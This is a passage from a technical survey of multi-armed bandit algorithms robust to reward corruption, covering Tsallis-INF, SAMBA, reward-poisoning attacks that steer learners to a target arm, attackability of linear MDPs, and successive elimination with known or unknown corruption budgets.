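With a = 1/2, R is of order C∞ + L. If C∞ is larger than L, a smaller a, of order √(L/C∞), improves the bound to √(C∞L), which is √(C∞K(log T)/Δ) when all gaps equal Δ. This bound applies to regret on the corrupted rewards. Regret on the clean rewards may be larger by 2C∞, so its bound is still of order C∞ + L.

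Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, restate the theorem with all its constants, so it can be applied to the example. For ten arms and a million rounds, the bound is about 5,430 without corruption. With C∞ = 122, it is about 5,670 on corrupted rewards and 5,920 on clean ones. They also reduce the logarithm. In the example, it falls from 13.8 to about 7.0 in the leading term, but the whole bound falls only to about 5,070 because another term dominates. Under heavy corruption, their bound has roughly log(T/C∞) where the original has log T.

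Both analyses assume that only one arm is best. Zimmert and Seldin found in experiments that having several best arms did no harm, and conjectured that only the proof needs the assumption. Hu and Chen credit later work by Jin and colleagues with removing it. The guarantee also covers only expected total regret, whereas Lykouris and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues bound the regret of nearly every run.

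### A policy gradient with simple updates

Tsallis-INF must solve an optimisation problem in every round to find its probabilities. In *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, Liu, Wang and Fang (2025) sought the same growth of regret with T using a few additions and multiplications per arm. They analysed SAMBA, a policy-gradient method that Walton and Denisov had designed for uncorrupted bandits. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, in the direction that should raise the expected reward.

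SAMBA calls the arm with the highest probability the leader. When another arm a pays a reward R, its probability pₐ rises by αpₐR, where α is a fixed step size. When the leader pays R, the probability of every other arm falls by αpₐ²R divided by the leader's probability. The leader then takes whatever probability remains. With α = 0.1, a success raises a non-leader's probability from 0.01 to 0.011. If the leader's probability is 0.91, a success of the leader lowers the other arm's from 0.01 to 0.009989. The second change is much smaller, but the leader gets 91 times as many turns. On average, a non-leader's probability changes by

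αpₐ² × (its mean reward − the leader's mean reward),

so it tends to rise only if the arm is better than the leader.

This calculation multiplies each arm's mean reward by the probability of drawing that arm, which is valid only if the adversary fixes the mean before the draw. Liu, Wang and Fang therefore assume a weak adversary, whose corruption is measured by the largest change to any arm's mean.

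SAMBA stores only the current probabilities, so a false reward enters the calculation only once. Liu, Wang and Fang argue that the number of rounds the learner needs to undo a corruption is proportional to the corruption's size. They obtain clean regret of order K(log T)/Δ + C∞/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. This bound has one fewer logarithm than BARBAT's, but its corruption term is larger by a factor of 1/Δ, which is ten in the running example. They call the result asymptotically optimal, which is true of how the bound grows with T and C∞ when the gap is fixed.

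The step size α is another difficulty. The theorem requires α to be less than Δ/(r* − Δ), where r* is the best arm's mean. This limit is 0.2 in the example, but a learner that does not know the gap Δ cannot calculate it. Liu, Wang and Fang build on a guarantee for uncorrupted bandits of K(log T)/(αΔ) plus a constant. Their O notation treats α as fixed, but a smaller gap requires a smaller α, so the guarantee grows more like 1/Δ² than 1/Δ.

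In their comparison of methods, Liu, Wang and Fang list the regret of Xu and Li's CBARBAR as order C∞ plus the sum of (log T)²/Δ. If that is right, BARBAT was not the first method to remove the factor K, although Hu and Chen present BARBAT as the answer to Gupta and colleagues' open question.

### Fast learning makes linear loss unavoidable

The example with swapped rewards rules out regret below order C∞ when regret is measured on the clean rewards. When regret is measured on the corrupted rewards, EXP3's worst-case guarantee stays below that order if corruption is heavy. Lykouris and colleagues prove that a learner with logarithmic regret on uncorrupted bandits loses this protection.

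Their theorem concerns two arms and any learner whose expected regret without corruption is at most a constant times (log T)/Δ. It finds a corruption level between any two chosen powers of T, such as T^0.4 and T^0.6, at which the learner's regret is, with constant probability, at least proportional to the corruption. The construction works as follows:

1. Without corruption, arm 1 has mean 1/2 − Δ and arm 2 has mean 1/2. To keep its regret logarithmic, the learner can play arm 1 only order (log T)/Δ² times.
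2. Divide the rounds between the two powers of T into intervals, each twice as long as all the rounds before it. There are order log T intervals, so in at least one of them the learner plays arm 1 only a constant number of times on average. Suppose this interval runs from round n to round 3n.
3. Now let arm 1's true mean be 1/2 + Δ. The adversary lowers it to 1/2 − Δ for the first n rounds and then stops.
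4. Up to round n, the learner sees exactly what it would have seen if arm 1 were inferior. After that it plays arm 1 so rarely that, with constant probability, it does not notice the change before round 3n.

With Δ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the adversary lowers arm 1's mean from 0.6 to 0.4 for 10,000 rounds, an expected corruption of 2,000. A learner that plays arm 2 until round 30,000 earns about 1,000 more than it would have on arm 1 in the first 10,000 rounds and about 2,000 less in the next 20,000, so its regret on corrupted rewards is about 1,000. Its regret on clean rewards is 3,000, because it loses 0.1 in every round.

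The adversary in this proof decides everything in advance, so hiding the learner's random draw cannot help. The result holds even if the learner knows that the corruption is either zero or one particular amount.

Tsallis-INF has logarithmic regret without corruption and regret of order √C∞ on corrupted rewards when C∞ is large. This is compatible with the theorem, because Tsallis-INF's bound applies to the average regret over all runs, while the theorem guarantees large regret in a constant fraction of runs. In other runs, the learner may detect early that arm 1 has improved. It then keeps its gain from the first n rounds and finishes ahead of both fixed arms, so its regret is negative. These negative regrets can offset the positive ones in the average.

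Lykouris and colleagues extend the argument to learners whose uncorrupted regret grows faster than log T but more slowly than (log T)². The expected regret of these learners, with negative values counted as zero, is still almost proportional to the corruption. Gupta and colleagues point out that this does not rule out better performance on corrupted rewards by a learner whose uncorrupted regret grows as a higher power of log T.

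## How an adversary that sees the choices defeats randomised learners

The multi-layer race, BARBAR, Tsallis-INF and SAMBA all need the adversary to choose its corruption before the learner draws its action. A strong adversary sees the action first, so it uses its corruption budget only on changes that reach the learner. This reduces the budget it needs most on arms that the learner rarely plays.

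The simple ε-greedy learner illustrates the size of the saving. In each round, it explores with a small probability ε by playing an arm chosen uniformly at random. Otherwise, it plays the arm with the highest average reward so far. In the ten-arm example, ε = 0.01 gives each arm an exploration pull with probability 0.001 per round, or about 1,000 pulls in a million rounds. Suppose an early attack has put an inferior arm in the lead, so that the learner plays the best arm only when it explores. To keep the inferior arm in the lead, the adversary must hold the best arm's observed mean just below 0.5 by lowering it slightly more than 0.1.

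A strong adversary needs to make this reduction only on the 1,000 pulls of the best arm, which takes about 100 units of corruption in total. A weak adversary does not know which rounds those will be, so it must prepare the reduction in all million rounds, which takes about 100,000 units. Regret is about 99,900 either way. The weak adversary needs 1,000 times as much corruption, and this factor is 1/p for an arm that the learner plays with probability p.

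The weak adversary cannot reduce the total corruption it needs by concentrating it in a few rounds, because each unit it prepares for the best arm has the same 0.001 chance of reaching the learner, regardless of the round.

### Exploration that fades

Exploring at a constant rate makes regret grow in proportion to T even without corruption, so ε-greedy usually lets ε fall as 1/t. Suppose the learner plays arms at random for the first 5,000 rounds, then explores each arm with probability 500/t. It makes about 850 exploration pulls of each arm in the first 10,000 rounds and about 2,300 in the remaining 990,000.

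A weak adversary can erase every success of the best arm in the first 10,000 rounds and then stop, using about 6,000 units of corruption. Later rewards are uncorrupted, but by round one million they have raised the arm's average only to about 0.44, so an inferior arm still leads. The attack takes far less corruption than 100,000 units because the adversary acts while each arm's exploration probability is still between 0.05 and 0.1. A strong adversary needs only a little over 315 units, to lower the arm's mean by 0.1 on each of its 3,150 pulls.

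Wang and colleagues write that a weak adversary has to corrupt the best arm in all T rounds to do the damage that a strong adversary does with a small budget. This is true when the learner's exploration is steady and hidden, but not when exploration decreases over time or when the learner is deterministic, like UCB, so that a weak adversary can compute its next arm.

### Small probabilities magnify false rewards

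EXP3 and Tsallis-INF estimate losses by importance weighting, so they multiply the loss of an arm drawn with probability 0.001 by 1,000. Di and Gu identify this as the main difficulty in making such learners robust to a strong adversary. The adversary can corrupt only the rounds in which the learner draws a rare arm, and each unit of corruption then shifts the loss estimate by 1/p, where p is the probability of drawing that arm. In the ten-arm example, a single false failure lowers an arm's weight in EXP3 by 0.7 per cent at the start, but by about half once the arm's probability has fallen to 0.001.

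A weak adversary gets no such advantage on average. If it prepares a change of 1 for the rare arm, the estimate shifts by 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise not at all, which averages to 1. Moving the arm's total estimated loss by 100,000 therefore costs a weak adversary about 100,000 and a strong one about 100, the same figures as for ε-greedy. Dividing by p is not the root of the problem, since ε-greedy uses plain averages and is just as exposed. In both cases a thousand observations have to stand for a million rounds, so each false one counts for a thousand. (For linear rewards, Di and Gu construct an estimator that avoids this amplification.)

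BARBAR has the same weakness. In the earlier example of an epoch with 100,000 rounds and 500 planned pulls of an arm, a weak adversary needed a total corruption of 1,000 to move the arm's average by 0.01, whereas a strong adversary needs only 5.

The multi-layer race is also vulnerable, even though a strong adversary sees the arm but not the layer that chose it. Once the fast layers have dropped the best arm, only slower layers still play it, so when the adversary sees that arm, it can infer that a slower layer chose it. It can then direct its whole budget at the slower layers, which random sampling was meant to protect.

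### Steering a learner to a chosen arm

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied an adversary that tries to make the learner play a chosen inferior arm, the target, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. This is a more specific aim than causing regret. In each round, the adversary sees which arm the learner plays and the resulting reward, and it can subtract any amount from that reward.

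An adversary that knew every arm's mean reward could easily make the learner favour a target arm. Whenever the learner played another arm, the adversary would subtract enough from the reward to bring that arm's mean slightly below the target's. The learner would then face an ordinary bandit in which the target is the best arm. If its regret is logarithmic, it plays the other arms only order log T times, so the total corruption is also only order log T. Raising the target's rewards would work too, but the adversary would have to alter the reward in nearly every round.

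Jun and colleagues showed that the adversary can do almost as well without knowing the means. Against ε-greedy, it lowers the reward of each non-target arm just enough to keep that arm's average below the target's by twice the target's confidence radius. The target's average will fluctuate later, but with high probability by less than this margin, so the learner plays the target whenever it isn't exploring. If exploration falls as 1/t, the cost is of order

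(the sum of the other arms' leads over the target) × log T + σK√(log T),

where σ measures the random spread of the rewards and an arm's lead is the amount, if any, by which its true mean exceeds the target's.

Against UCB, larger reductions in reward can lower the total corruption an attack needs. If the adversary keeps an arm's average at least Δ₀ below the target's, UCB plays that arm at most 2 + 9σ²(log T)/Δ₀² times. An adversary that knows T can set Δ₀ to 3σ√(log T), which limits each non-target arm to three pulls and reduces the total corruption to order Kσ√(log T). *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) also gives an attack on UCB whose total corruption grows as √(log T), and proves a lower bound that matches it up to a factor of log log T.

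These lowest-corruption attacks require unbounded rewards. With σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, Δ₀ would be about 5.6, so the adversary would have to report rewards far below zero. When the reward is whether an ad gets a click, the total corruption is of order log T, as in the attack on UCB that erased 67 clicks. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that bounded rewards need a separate analysis.

In their simulations, two arms had normally distributed rewards and the worse arm was the target. With a gap of 0.1 between the arms' mean rewards, ε-greedy played the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without an attack. UCB played it in all but 2 of ten million rounds under attack and in 156 without one. Most of the corruption against UCB came near the beginning. Di and Gu also credit Fang Liu and Ness Shroff's *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) with showing that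 small amounts of corruption can steer standard learners to a target arm.

EXP3's guarantee for arbitrary rewards doesn't protect it here, and even helps the adversary. Suppose the adversary in the ten-arm example targets an inferior arm and reports 0 for every other arm. EXP3's regret on the reported rewards is at most about 6,800. Each pull of another arm adds 0.5 to that regret on average, so EXP3 makes at most about 13,600 such pulls. The adversary erases at most 0.6 successes per such pull on average, so it erases at most about 8,200 in expectation, while clean regret is at least 98,600. A weak adversary would need a C∞ of at least 45,900 to do the same damage, because EXP3's clean regret against such an adversary is at most 6,800 + 2C∞.

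*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that if any learner's regret on adversarially chosen rewards grows more slowly than T, an adversary can make it play a target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The total corruption needed also grows more slowly than T.

### Low regret makes the attack cheap

Wang and colleagues state the underlying limit as a theorem. If a learner has regret R_T without corruption, a strong adversary with a budget of order R_T can force it into regret proportional to T. They adapt it from Zuo's work and from *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022), whose proof compares two bandits that the learner cannot tell apart. With the numbers of the ten-arm example, the argument runs as follows:

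1. Assume that the learner's expected regret is at most 6,800 on every uncorrupted bandit with ten arms and 0/1 rewards, as EXP3's is.
2. In world A, arm 1 has mean 0.6 and the other nine have mean 0.5. Each pull of an inferior arm costs 0.1, so the learner makes at most 68,000 such pulls on average.
3. Nine arms share these pulls, so at least one of them gets no more than about 7,560 on average. Call it arm 2.
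4. A count can exceed twice its average in at most half of all runs. In at least half of them, then, the learner plays arm 2 no more than about 15,100 times.
5. World B is the same except that arm 2 has mean 0.7 and is therefore the best arm. Whenever the learner plays arm 2, the adversary turns two in seven of its successes into failures, which lowers its observed mean to 0.5. This costs 0.2 per pull on average, so a budget of about 3,000 covers 15,100 pulls.
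6. While the budget lasts, the learner's observations follow the same distribution in both worlds, so it plays arm 2 as rarely in world B as in world A. In about half of all runs it plays other arms in at least 984,900 rounds and loses at least 0.1 in each, for a regret of about 98,500.

The original proof uses noiseless rewards and gives an attack budget of order R_T/K. The attack needs a smaller budget when there are more arms because the learner spreads its few pulls of inferior arms over more of them.

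The argument covers learners that choose at random, because it depends only on their regret. Seeing the action matters to the adversary only in step 5. A weak adversary would have to prepare the reduction of 0.2 in every round, for a total corruption of 200,000, unless it could predict when the learner will play arm 2. The theorem also shows that learners with lower regret are easier to attack, because they play inferior arms less often and so give the adversary fewer observations to falsify. If regret is logarithmic, a logarithmic budget is enough.

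The first premise changes if the learner knows the budget. The learner in the proof doesn't, so it behaves the same way whether the budget is zero or 3,000. A learner that knew the budget was 3,000 would keep playing each inferior arm until that much corruption could no longer hide a mean of 0.7. This takes at least 15,000 pulls of each of the nine arms, so its regret in world A would be at least 13,500 instead of 6,800. With regret that high, the theorem no longer shows that a budget of 3,000 is enough to mislead the learner.

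*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* describes a learner that makes this trade explicitly by taking an assumed budget C̄ as input. For K separate arms, its regret is of order K√T + KC̄, up to logarithmic factors, as long as the true corruption does not exceed C̄. If it does, the guarantee is no better than regret proportional to T. The theorem shows that this loss of protection is unavoidable, and Wang and colleagues use it to derive what a learner can guarantee without knowing the budget.

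### Decision processes that resist cheap poisoning

In an ordinary bandit, the adversary can make one arm look worse without affecting how the others look. In an MDP, shared features or later states can link rewards, which can make it impossible to attack a particular policy with only a little corruption.

Xuezhou Zhang and others (2020) studied adaptive reward poisoning in tabular MDPs, where each state-action pair has its own unrelated reward. The adversary could change each reward by at most a fixed amount, and whether it could enforce a target policy depended on whether this amount exceeded a critical threshold. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, recover this threshold as a special case of a test for linear MDPs.

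A linear MDP extends the linear bandit to several states. Each state-action pair has d known numerical features, and the expected reward is again a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The transition probabilities are also linear in the features. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than T. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a linear MDP attackable for a target policy if a strong adversary can make any no-regret learner follow that policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, using total corruption that grows more slowly than T.

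Their test looks for false reward weights that satisfy three conditions:

1. In every state that the target policy can reach, the target action is worth at least ε more than any other action, counting later rewards.
2. The rewards of the target actions in those states stay exactly as they are.
3. The false weights stay within a fixed size limit.

The process is attackable if and only if the largest possible ε is positive. With finitely many states and actions, standard software can compute this ε efficiently. The second condition keeps the total corruption small, because the adversary changes nothing when the learner follows the target policy.

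A bandit with two ads shows how features can prevent an attack. Suppose each ad has one feature, 0.5 for the target and 1 for its rival, and the true weight is 0.6. The target's mean reward is then 0.3 and the rival's is 0.6. If the attacker leaves the target's rewards unchanged, the weight must be 0.6, so no false weight can make the rival look worse than the target, and the largest ε is −0.3.

Now suppose the ads have a second feature, so that the target is (0.5, 0) and the rival is (0.8, 0.6), with true weights of 0.6 and 0.2. The mean rewards are still 0.3 and 0.6. A false second weight of −0.6 lowers the rival's apparent mean to 0.12 and leaves the target's unchanged. The adversary corrupts the reward by 0.48 each time the learner shows the rival, and a no-regret learner soon stops showing it.

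Shared states can block an attack even when every reward is separate. Suppose the target action on the first page gives a reward of 0.1 and leads with equal probability to page X, where the target policy earns 0, or page Y, where it earns 1. Another action always leads to Y. If reported rewards cannot be negative, the other action is worth at least 1, while the target action is worth 0.6. Reducing the reward on Y would remove the difference, but the target policy also reaches Y in half of all episodes, and the adversary would have to corrupt the reward in every one of those episodes.

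When ε is positive, the attack follows directly from the test. The adversary reports rewards based on the false weights whenever the learner departs from the target policy, which a no-regret learner does less and less often. When ε is not positive, the proof shows that no adversary can steer LSVI-UCB to the target with little corruption. LSVI-UCB is a standard learner that fits linear estimates of future reward and adds a bonus for uncertainty. A verdict of "robust" therefore applies to only one target policy, and it leaves open whether an adversary could, with little corruption, steer some other no-regret learner to that policy or cause regret in another way.

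This attack assumes that the adversary knows the process. For an adversary that does not, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues propose a two-stage attack. It first steers the learner to the target policy while gathering data, then penalises only departures from that policy. Under several further conditions, including a particular type of optimistic learner, the total corruption is of order d^(3/2)H^(5/2)T^(3/4), multiplied by a factor that grows as the achievable ε shrinks. The exponent of T is below 1, but the other factors are large. With d = H = 10 and a million episodes, the bound is over 300 million before constants, while changing every reward by 1 would add up to only 10 million.

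They tested the characterisation on three simulated control tasks, Half-Cheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum. These tasks are not linear, so a neural network first learned an approximate linear description of each. The target policies were to run backwards, climb the opposite hill and hold the pendulum out sideways. The network learns a different description each time, so the same task can come out as vulnerable in one trial and robust in another. They collected 100 descriptions of each kind and ran each for up to 20,000 episodes.

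| Task | Predicted vulnerable: learner adopted the target policy | Predicted robust: learner did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

A second measure, whether the adversary's total corruption levelled off over time, matched the prediction in every vulnerable case and in 92 to 95 per cent of the robust ones. The attack reached its goal in 7 to 12 per cent of the cases the test had classed as robust, so the test predicts an attack's success more reliably than its failure. Both measures are indirect. A curve over 20,000 episodes cannot establish how total corruption grows as the number of episodes increases without limit. Policies were compared by the distance between their network weights, but networks with different weights can behave alike.

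The paper claims accurate prediction "in the original environments" in its conclusion, but says in its theoretical discussion that the guarantee may not carry over to them. The second statement is safer to rely on, because the same Half-Cheetah task can be classed as robust or vulnerable depending on which description of it the network happened to learn. The result therefore applies only to the learned description.

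## Elimination with wider confidence intervals when the budget is known

A learner that knows the adversary's budget C does not need to hide its choices. Corruption can shift an arm's average over N pulls by at most C/N, whether or not the adversary saw each pull before it acted, so a confidence interval widened by C/N on each side still contains the true mean. Lykouris and colleagues added this term to plain elimination as a defence against weak adversaries. Wang and colleagues, who call the method SE-WR ("successive elimination with wide confidence radius"), showed that it also works against strong ones.

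SE-WR takes K, T, C and an acceptable failure probability δ as inputs, and starts with all arms on its list. It repeats these steps until round T:

1. Pull every arm on the list once.
2. Update each arm's average observed reward. All arms on the list have now had the same number of pulls, N.
3. Set the radius to √(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N.
4. Drop every arm whose average is more than two radii below the highest average.

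The corruption term shrinks faster than the chance term. In the ten-arm example with C = 100 and δ = K/T, the radius after 100 pulls is 0.53 for chance plus 1 for corruption. After 10,000 pulls it is 0.053 plus 0.01. The learner therefore drops no arms in the early rounds, when a few false rewards can move an average a lot.

### Why the best arm survives and the others go

The proof treats chance and corruption separately:

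1. Imagine that each arm has a list of genuine rewards, drawn before the game, and that each pull reveals the next entry. The adversary can influence when the learner reads an entry but not what the entry is. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, then puts the average of the first N entries within √(log(2KT/δ)/N) of the arm's true mean, except with probability at most δ/(KT). There are K arms and at most T values of N, so with probability at least 1 − δ this holds for every arm throughout the game.
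2. The adversary can change the sum of an arm's N observed rewards by at most C, and so their average by at most C/N. Each observed average is therefore within one radius of the arm's true mean.
3. The best arm's average is at most one radius below its mean. Any other arm's average is at most one radius above its own mean, which is no higher. No average can then be more than two radii above the best arm's, so SE-WR never drops the best arm.
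4. Take an arm with gap Δ. Its average is at most one radius above its mean, and the best arm's average is at most one radius below its mean, so the two averages differ by at least Δ minus two radii. Once Δ exceeds four radii, this difference exceeds two radii and SE-WR drops the arm.

These steps all work even if the adversary knows the learner's choice. SE-WR plays in a fixed rotation, so any adversary can predict its choices.

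The threshold in step 3 allows for C of corruption on the best arm and another C on its rival, but the adversary's total budget is only C. The best arm would therefore survive a total corruption of up to 2C.

Solving step 4 for N shows that an arm with gap Δ gets at most about

16 log(2KT/δ)/Δ² + 8C/Δ

pulls. (Wang and colleagues have 64 in place of 16.) Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the arm adds at most 16 log(2KT/δ)/Δ + 8C. With δ = K/T, the logarithm is a little over 2 log T, and the runs in which step 1 fails add at most K to the expected regret. The total is of order

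the sum over inferior arms of (log T)/Δ, plus KC.

In the ten-arm example, log(2KT/δ) is about 28.3. The sum of four radii falls to 0.1 after about 45,300 pulls of each arm with C = 0, and after about 53,000 with C = 100. The guaranteed regret rises from about 40,800 to about 47,700. These counts assume the worst case, in which chance and the adversary both push the averages as far in the wrong direction as the intervals allow. If the averages stay close to the true means, the algorithm eliminates an inferior arm when the sum of two radii reaches 0.1. With C = 0, that takes about 11,300 pulls, about as many as plain elimination needs.

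The guarantee no longer applies above a fairly small budget. When C is above about 820, four times the confidence radius is still larger than 0.1 after 100,000 pulls of each arm, which use up all million rounds.

The original analysis by Lykouris and colleagues had a larger corruption term, C/Δ per arm instead of C. Their proof requires C/N to be at most Δ/6, for which 6C/Δ pulls are enough, but it allows 6C/Δ² pulls. With C = 100 and Δ = 0.1, that is 60,000 pulls instead of 6,000. Over nine arms, the corruption part of the regret bound is then 54,000 instead of 5,400. Wang and colleagues prove the bound with the smaller term and present it as an improvement, but Lykouris and colleagues had already remarked, in a discussion of extensions, that C could replace C/Δ in this theorem.

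### Hiding the only arm that pays

No learner can avoid the factor K in KC against a strong adversary, even if it knows C. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, proved this for linear bandits with as many arms as dimensions, and Wang and colleagues restate the argument for ordinary bandits:

1. One arm always pays 1 and the others always pay 0. The learner doesn't know which arm pays.
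2. Whenever the learner pulls the paying arm, the adversary changes the 1 to a 0. Its budget covers C such pulls. Until it runs out, the learner sees only zeros, whichever arm pays.
3. Suppose that the learner sees only zeros for KC/2 rounds. Fewer than half of the arms can get more than C pulls each in that time, so at least half get C or fewer.
4. Since this is true of every run, some arm gets C or fewer pulls in at least half of all runs. Let that be the paying arm.
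5. In those runs the budget lasts for all KC/2 rounds. The learner pulls the paying arm at most C times and loses 1 in every other round, so its regret is at least KC/2 − C.

With ten arms and C = 100, the regret is at least 400. Knowing the budget doesn't help, because an arm that always gives a reward of 1 could still show 100 zeros. The learner has to pull an arm 101 times to rule it out, and may have to do this for most of the arms before it finds the best one. The size of the reward makes no difference, because if the arm gives 0.1 instead, the adversary can hide ten times as many rewards, but each missed reward adds a tenth as much regret.

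Even without corruption, a learner that does well on all bandits needs regret of order (log T)/Δ per inferior arm. Wang and colleagues add the two lower bounds together and conclude that SE-WR is optimal up to constant factors. Their formal statement is weaker than it looks, because it divides regret by log T and lets T grow without limit, which makes the corruption term disappear for any fixed C. The two separate bounds come from different bandits, but they do show that a guarantee for all bandits needs both terms.

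### Where the factor K comes from

A weak adversary with C∞ = C can do less damage than a strong one. Bogunovic and colleagues note that an adversary can set all rewards to 0 for the first C rounds, during which the learner can only guess. In the bandit where only one arm gives a reward, a weak adversary uses 1 unit of its budget in each of these rounds, whichever arm the learner pulls, while a strong adversary uses 1 unit only when the learner pulls the rewarding arm.

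Suppose the learner draws uniformly at random from ten arms until it sees a reward, and the adversary's budget is 100. The weak adversary can hide the rewarding arm for 100 rounds, which causes regret of about 90. The strong adversary spends an average of 0.1 per round, so its budget lasts about 1,000 rounds and causes regret of about 900. With K arms, the strong adversary causes about K times as much regret as the weak one.

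The difference is not just a weakness of this learner, since the corruption term of Hu and Chen's BARBAT has no factor K against a weak adversary. Wang and colleagues therefore say the same budget can have up to K times as much effect when a strong adversary uses it.

A deterministic learner such as SE-WR also incurs the factor K against weak adversaries, because they can predict its pulls and so keep C∞ equal to C.

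### Guarantees that do not depend on the gap

The bound of (log T)/Δ per arm is useless when the gap is very small. In a million rounds, an arm with a gap of 0.001 can add at most 1,000 to the learner's regret, yet the formula with its constants gives more than 450,000. Wang and colleagues therefore add a stopping rule, in two versions. SE-WR-Stop stops eliminating arms once each surviving arm has had a set number of pulls, then plays the survivors in rotation until the end.

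| Elimination stops when N exceeds | Order of the regret |
|---|---|
| T/K + C√(T/(K log(KT/δ))) | √(KT log T) + KC |
| T/K | √(KT(log T + C)) |

The derivation of the first bound splits the arms at a cutoff gap ε. Each arm with a larger gap adds at most order (log T)/ε + C to the regret before the learner drops it. The arms with smaller gaps add at most ε per round, or εT in total. The sum is K(log T)/ε + KC + εT, and ε = √(K(log T)/T) balances the first and last terms. The second bound uses a cruder count of the pulls, (log T + C)/Δ², which treats corruption like extra random noise. The sum is then K(log T + C)/ε + εT, and the best ε gives a bound of order √(KT(log T + C)).

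This reasoning also holds without a stopping rule. Ordinary SE-WR drops the arms with large gaps just as soon, and the others still add at most εT to the regret, so both bounds apply to it as well.

As a guarantee for a known budget, the second bound is never smaller in order than the first unless KC exceeds T, when both are useless. For ten arms, a million rounds and C = 100, ignoring constants, the first bound is about 12,800 and the second about 33,700. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the second bound's square-root dependence on C as better than the first's linear dependence. The second bound is useful because C multiplies T under the square root, a form that suits a later method for unknown budgets.

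### A simulation with known budgets

Wang and colleagues tested these methods on ten arms with means from 0.9 down to 0.45 in steps of 0.05. Each run lasted 200,000 rounds, and they averaged ten runs per setting. The adversary used Jun and colleagues' attack to steer the learner to a randomly chosen inferior arm, with budgets of 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000.

Without corruption, both versions of SE-WR-Stop did worse than the other methods. They stopped eliminating arms while some inferior ones remained, then kept playing those. Under attack, SE-WR and SE-WR-Stop did better than the alternatives, including Lykouris and colleagues' race between a fast and a slow copy, which was designed for weak adversaries.

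The paper reports that regret for SE-WR and its variants is sublinear, growing more slowly than the number of rounds, at all three positive budgets. That is hard to reconcile with the published radius when the budget is 9,000. If 200,000 rounds are split equally among ten arms, each arm gets 20,000 pulls, and twice the radius is still above 0.9. The largest true gap is 0.45, and using the whole budget on one comparison would add at most another 0.45 to the observed gap. If the simulation used this radius, SE-WR therefore eliminated no arm and played all ten equally often, so its regret grew linearly to about 45,000. Always playing the attacker's target would give an average regret of 50,000, so the defence would reduce regret only slightly at this budget.

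### A budget set too low or too high

The learner must choose a corruption budget to assume, and the adversary may exceed it. The table shows the effect of each choice in the ten-arm example. The second and third columns assume no corruption and averages that stay close to the true means. The last column gives the corruption an adversary needs to make the learner drop the best arm, using the decoy attack that defeated plain elimination.

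| Assumed budget | Pulls of each inferior arm | Regret without corruption | Corruption that removes the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,300 | 10,200 | 125 |
| 100 | 15,100 | 13,600 | 460 |
| 316 | 22,200 | 20,000 | 1,060 |
| 1,000 | 41,700 | 37,600 | 2,790 |
| 4,000 | 100,000 (never dropped) | 90,000 | 9,900 |

If the assumed budget is too low, the guarantee fails. With an assumed budget of 100, the slack in step 3 keeps the best arm safe up to a true corruption of 200. The decoy attack needs 460 and is over after about 4,200 rounds. Regret then ends at nearly 100,000, as it does for plain elimination, although the attack needs almost four times as much corruption with the wider intervals.

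If the assumed budget is too high, the learner explores more than it needs to. Lykouris and colleagues point out that the regret includes a term proportional to the assumed budget even if nobody corrupts the data. An assumed budget of 1,000 adds about 27,400 to the regret on clean data. If the assumed budget is above about 3,300, SE-WR can't drop any arm within a million rounds, so it does no better than choosing arms at random.

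Some of this extra exploration is unavoidable against a strong adversary. The two-world argument used against learners with low regret shows that any learner that tolerates a corruption of 3,000 must lose at least 13,500 on clean data. SE-WR with an assumed budget of 3,000 loses about 83,000, roughly six times this minimum.

For a learner that doesn't know the budget, Wang and colleagues suggest √(T/K) as a simple default for the budget, which is 316 in the example. The corruption term KC is then √(KT), and every learner has regret of at least this order on some uncorrupted bandit. Protection against corruption of order √(T/K) therefore doesn't change the order of the worst-case regret bound, up to logarithmic factors. It does increase the regret on an easy bandit, from 10,200 to 20,000 in the example. For larger corruption, the only guarantee is the trivial one that regret is at most of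 order T.

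## What it costs not to know the budget

SE-WR needs an assumed budget. If a learner doesn't have one, a single regret bound must hold for every value of C. Against a strong adversary, this requirement alone rules out many bounds.

### Limits on the exponents

The attack theorem shows that a budget of the same order as a learner's clean regret is enough to force regret proportional to T. Wang and colleagues derive two limits from this theorem. They consider a learner whose regret is of order T^α + C^β for every C, where 1/2 ≤ α < 1.

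1. When C = 0, the regret is of order T^α.
2. A strong adversary with a budget of order T^α can therefore force regret of order T.
3. At C = T^α, the bound equals T^α + T^(αβ). It can be true only if it is at least of order T, so αβ ≥ 1, which means β ≥ 1/α.

The same argument works for a multiplicative bound T^α·C^β, with C set to 1 when corruption is below 1. At C = T^α the bound is T^(α+αβ), which must be at least linear in T, so β ≥ 1/α − 1. The table gives the smallest exponents these limits allow and the budget, up to constants, at which a strong adversary can force linear regret in a million rounds.

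| Regret without corruption | Smallest additive term | Smallest multiplicative factor | Budget that forces linear regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^(1/2) | C² | C | 1,000 |
| T^(2/3) | C^1.5 | C^0.5 | 10,000 |
| T^(3/4) | C^1.33 | C^0.33 | 31,600 |

The first row matters most because √T is the best worst-case rate even on clean data. If a learner achieves that rate, its additive corruption term must grow at least as fast as C². For example, a bound of √T + C^1.5 would limit regret to order T^0.75 at C = √T, but the adversary can force regret of order T on such a learner at that level of corruption. With a known budget, the corruption term grows in proportion to C.

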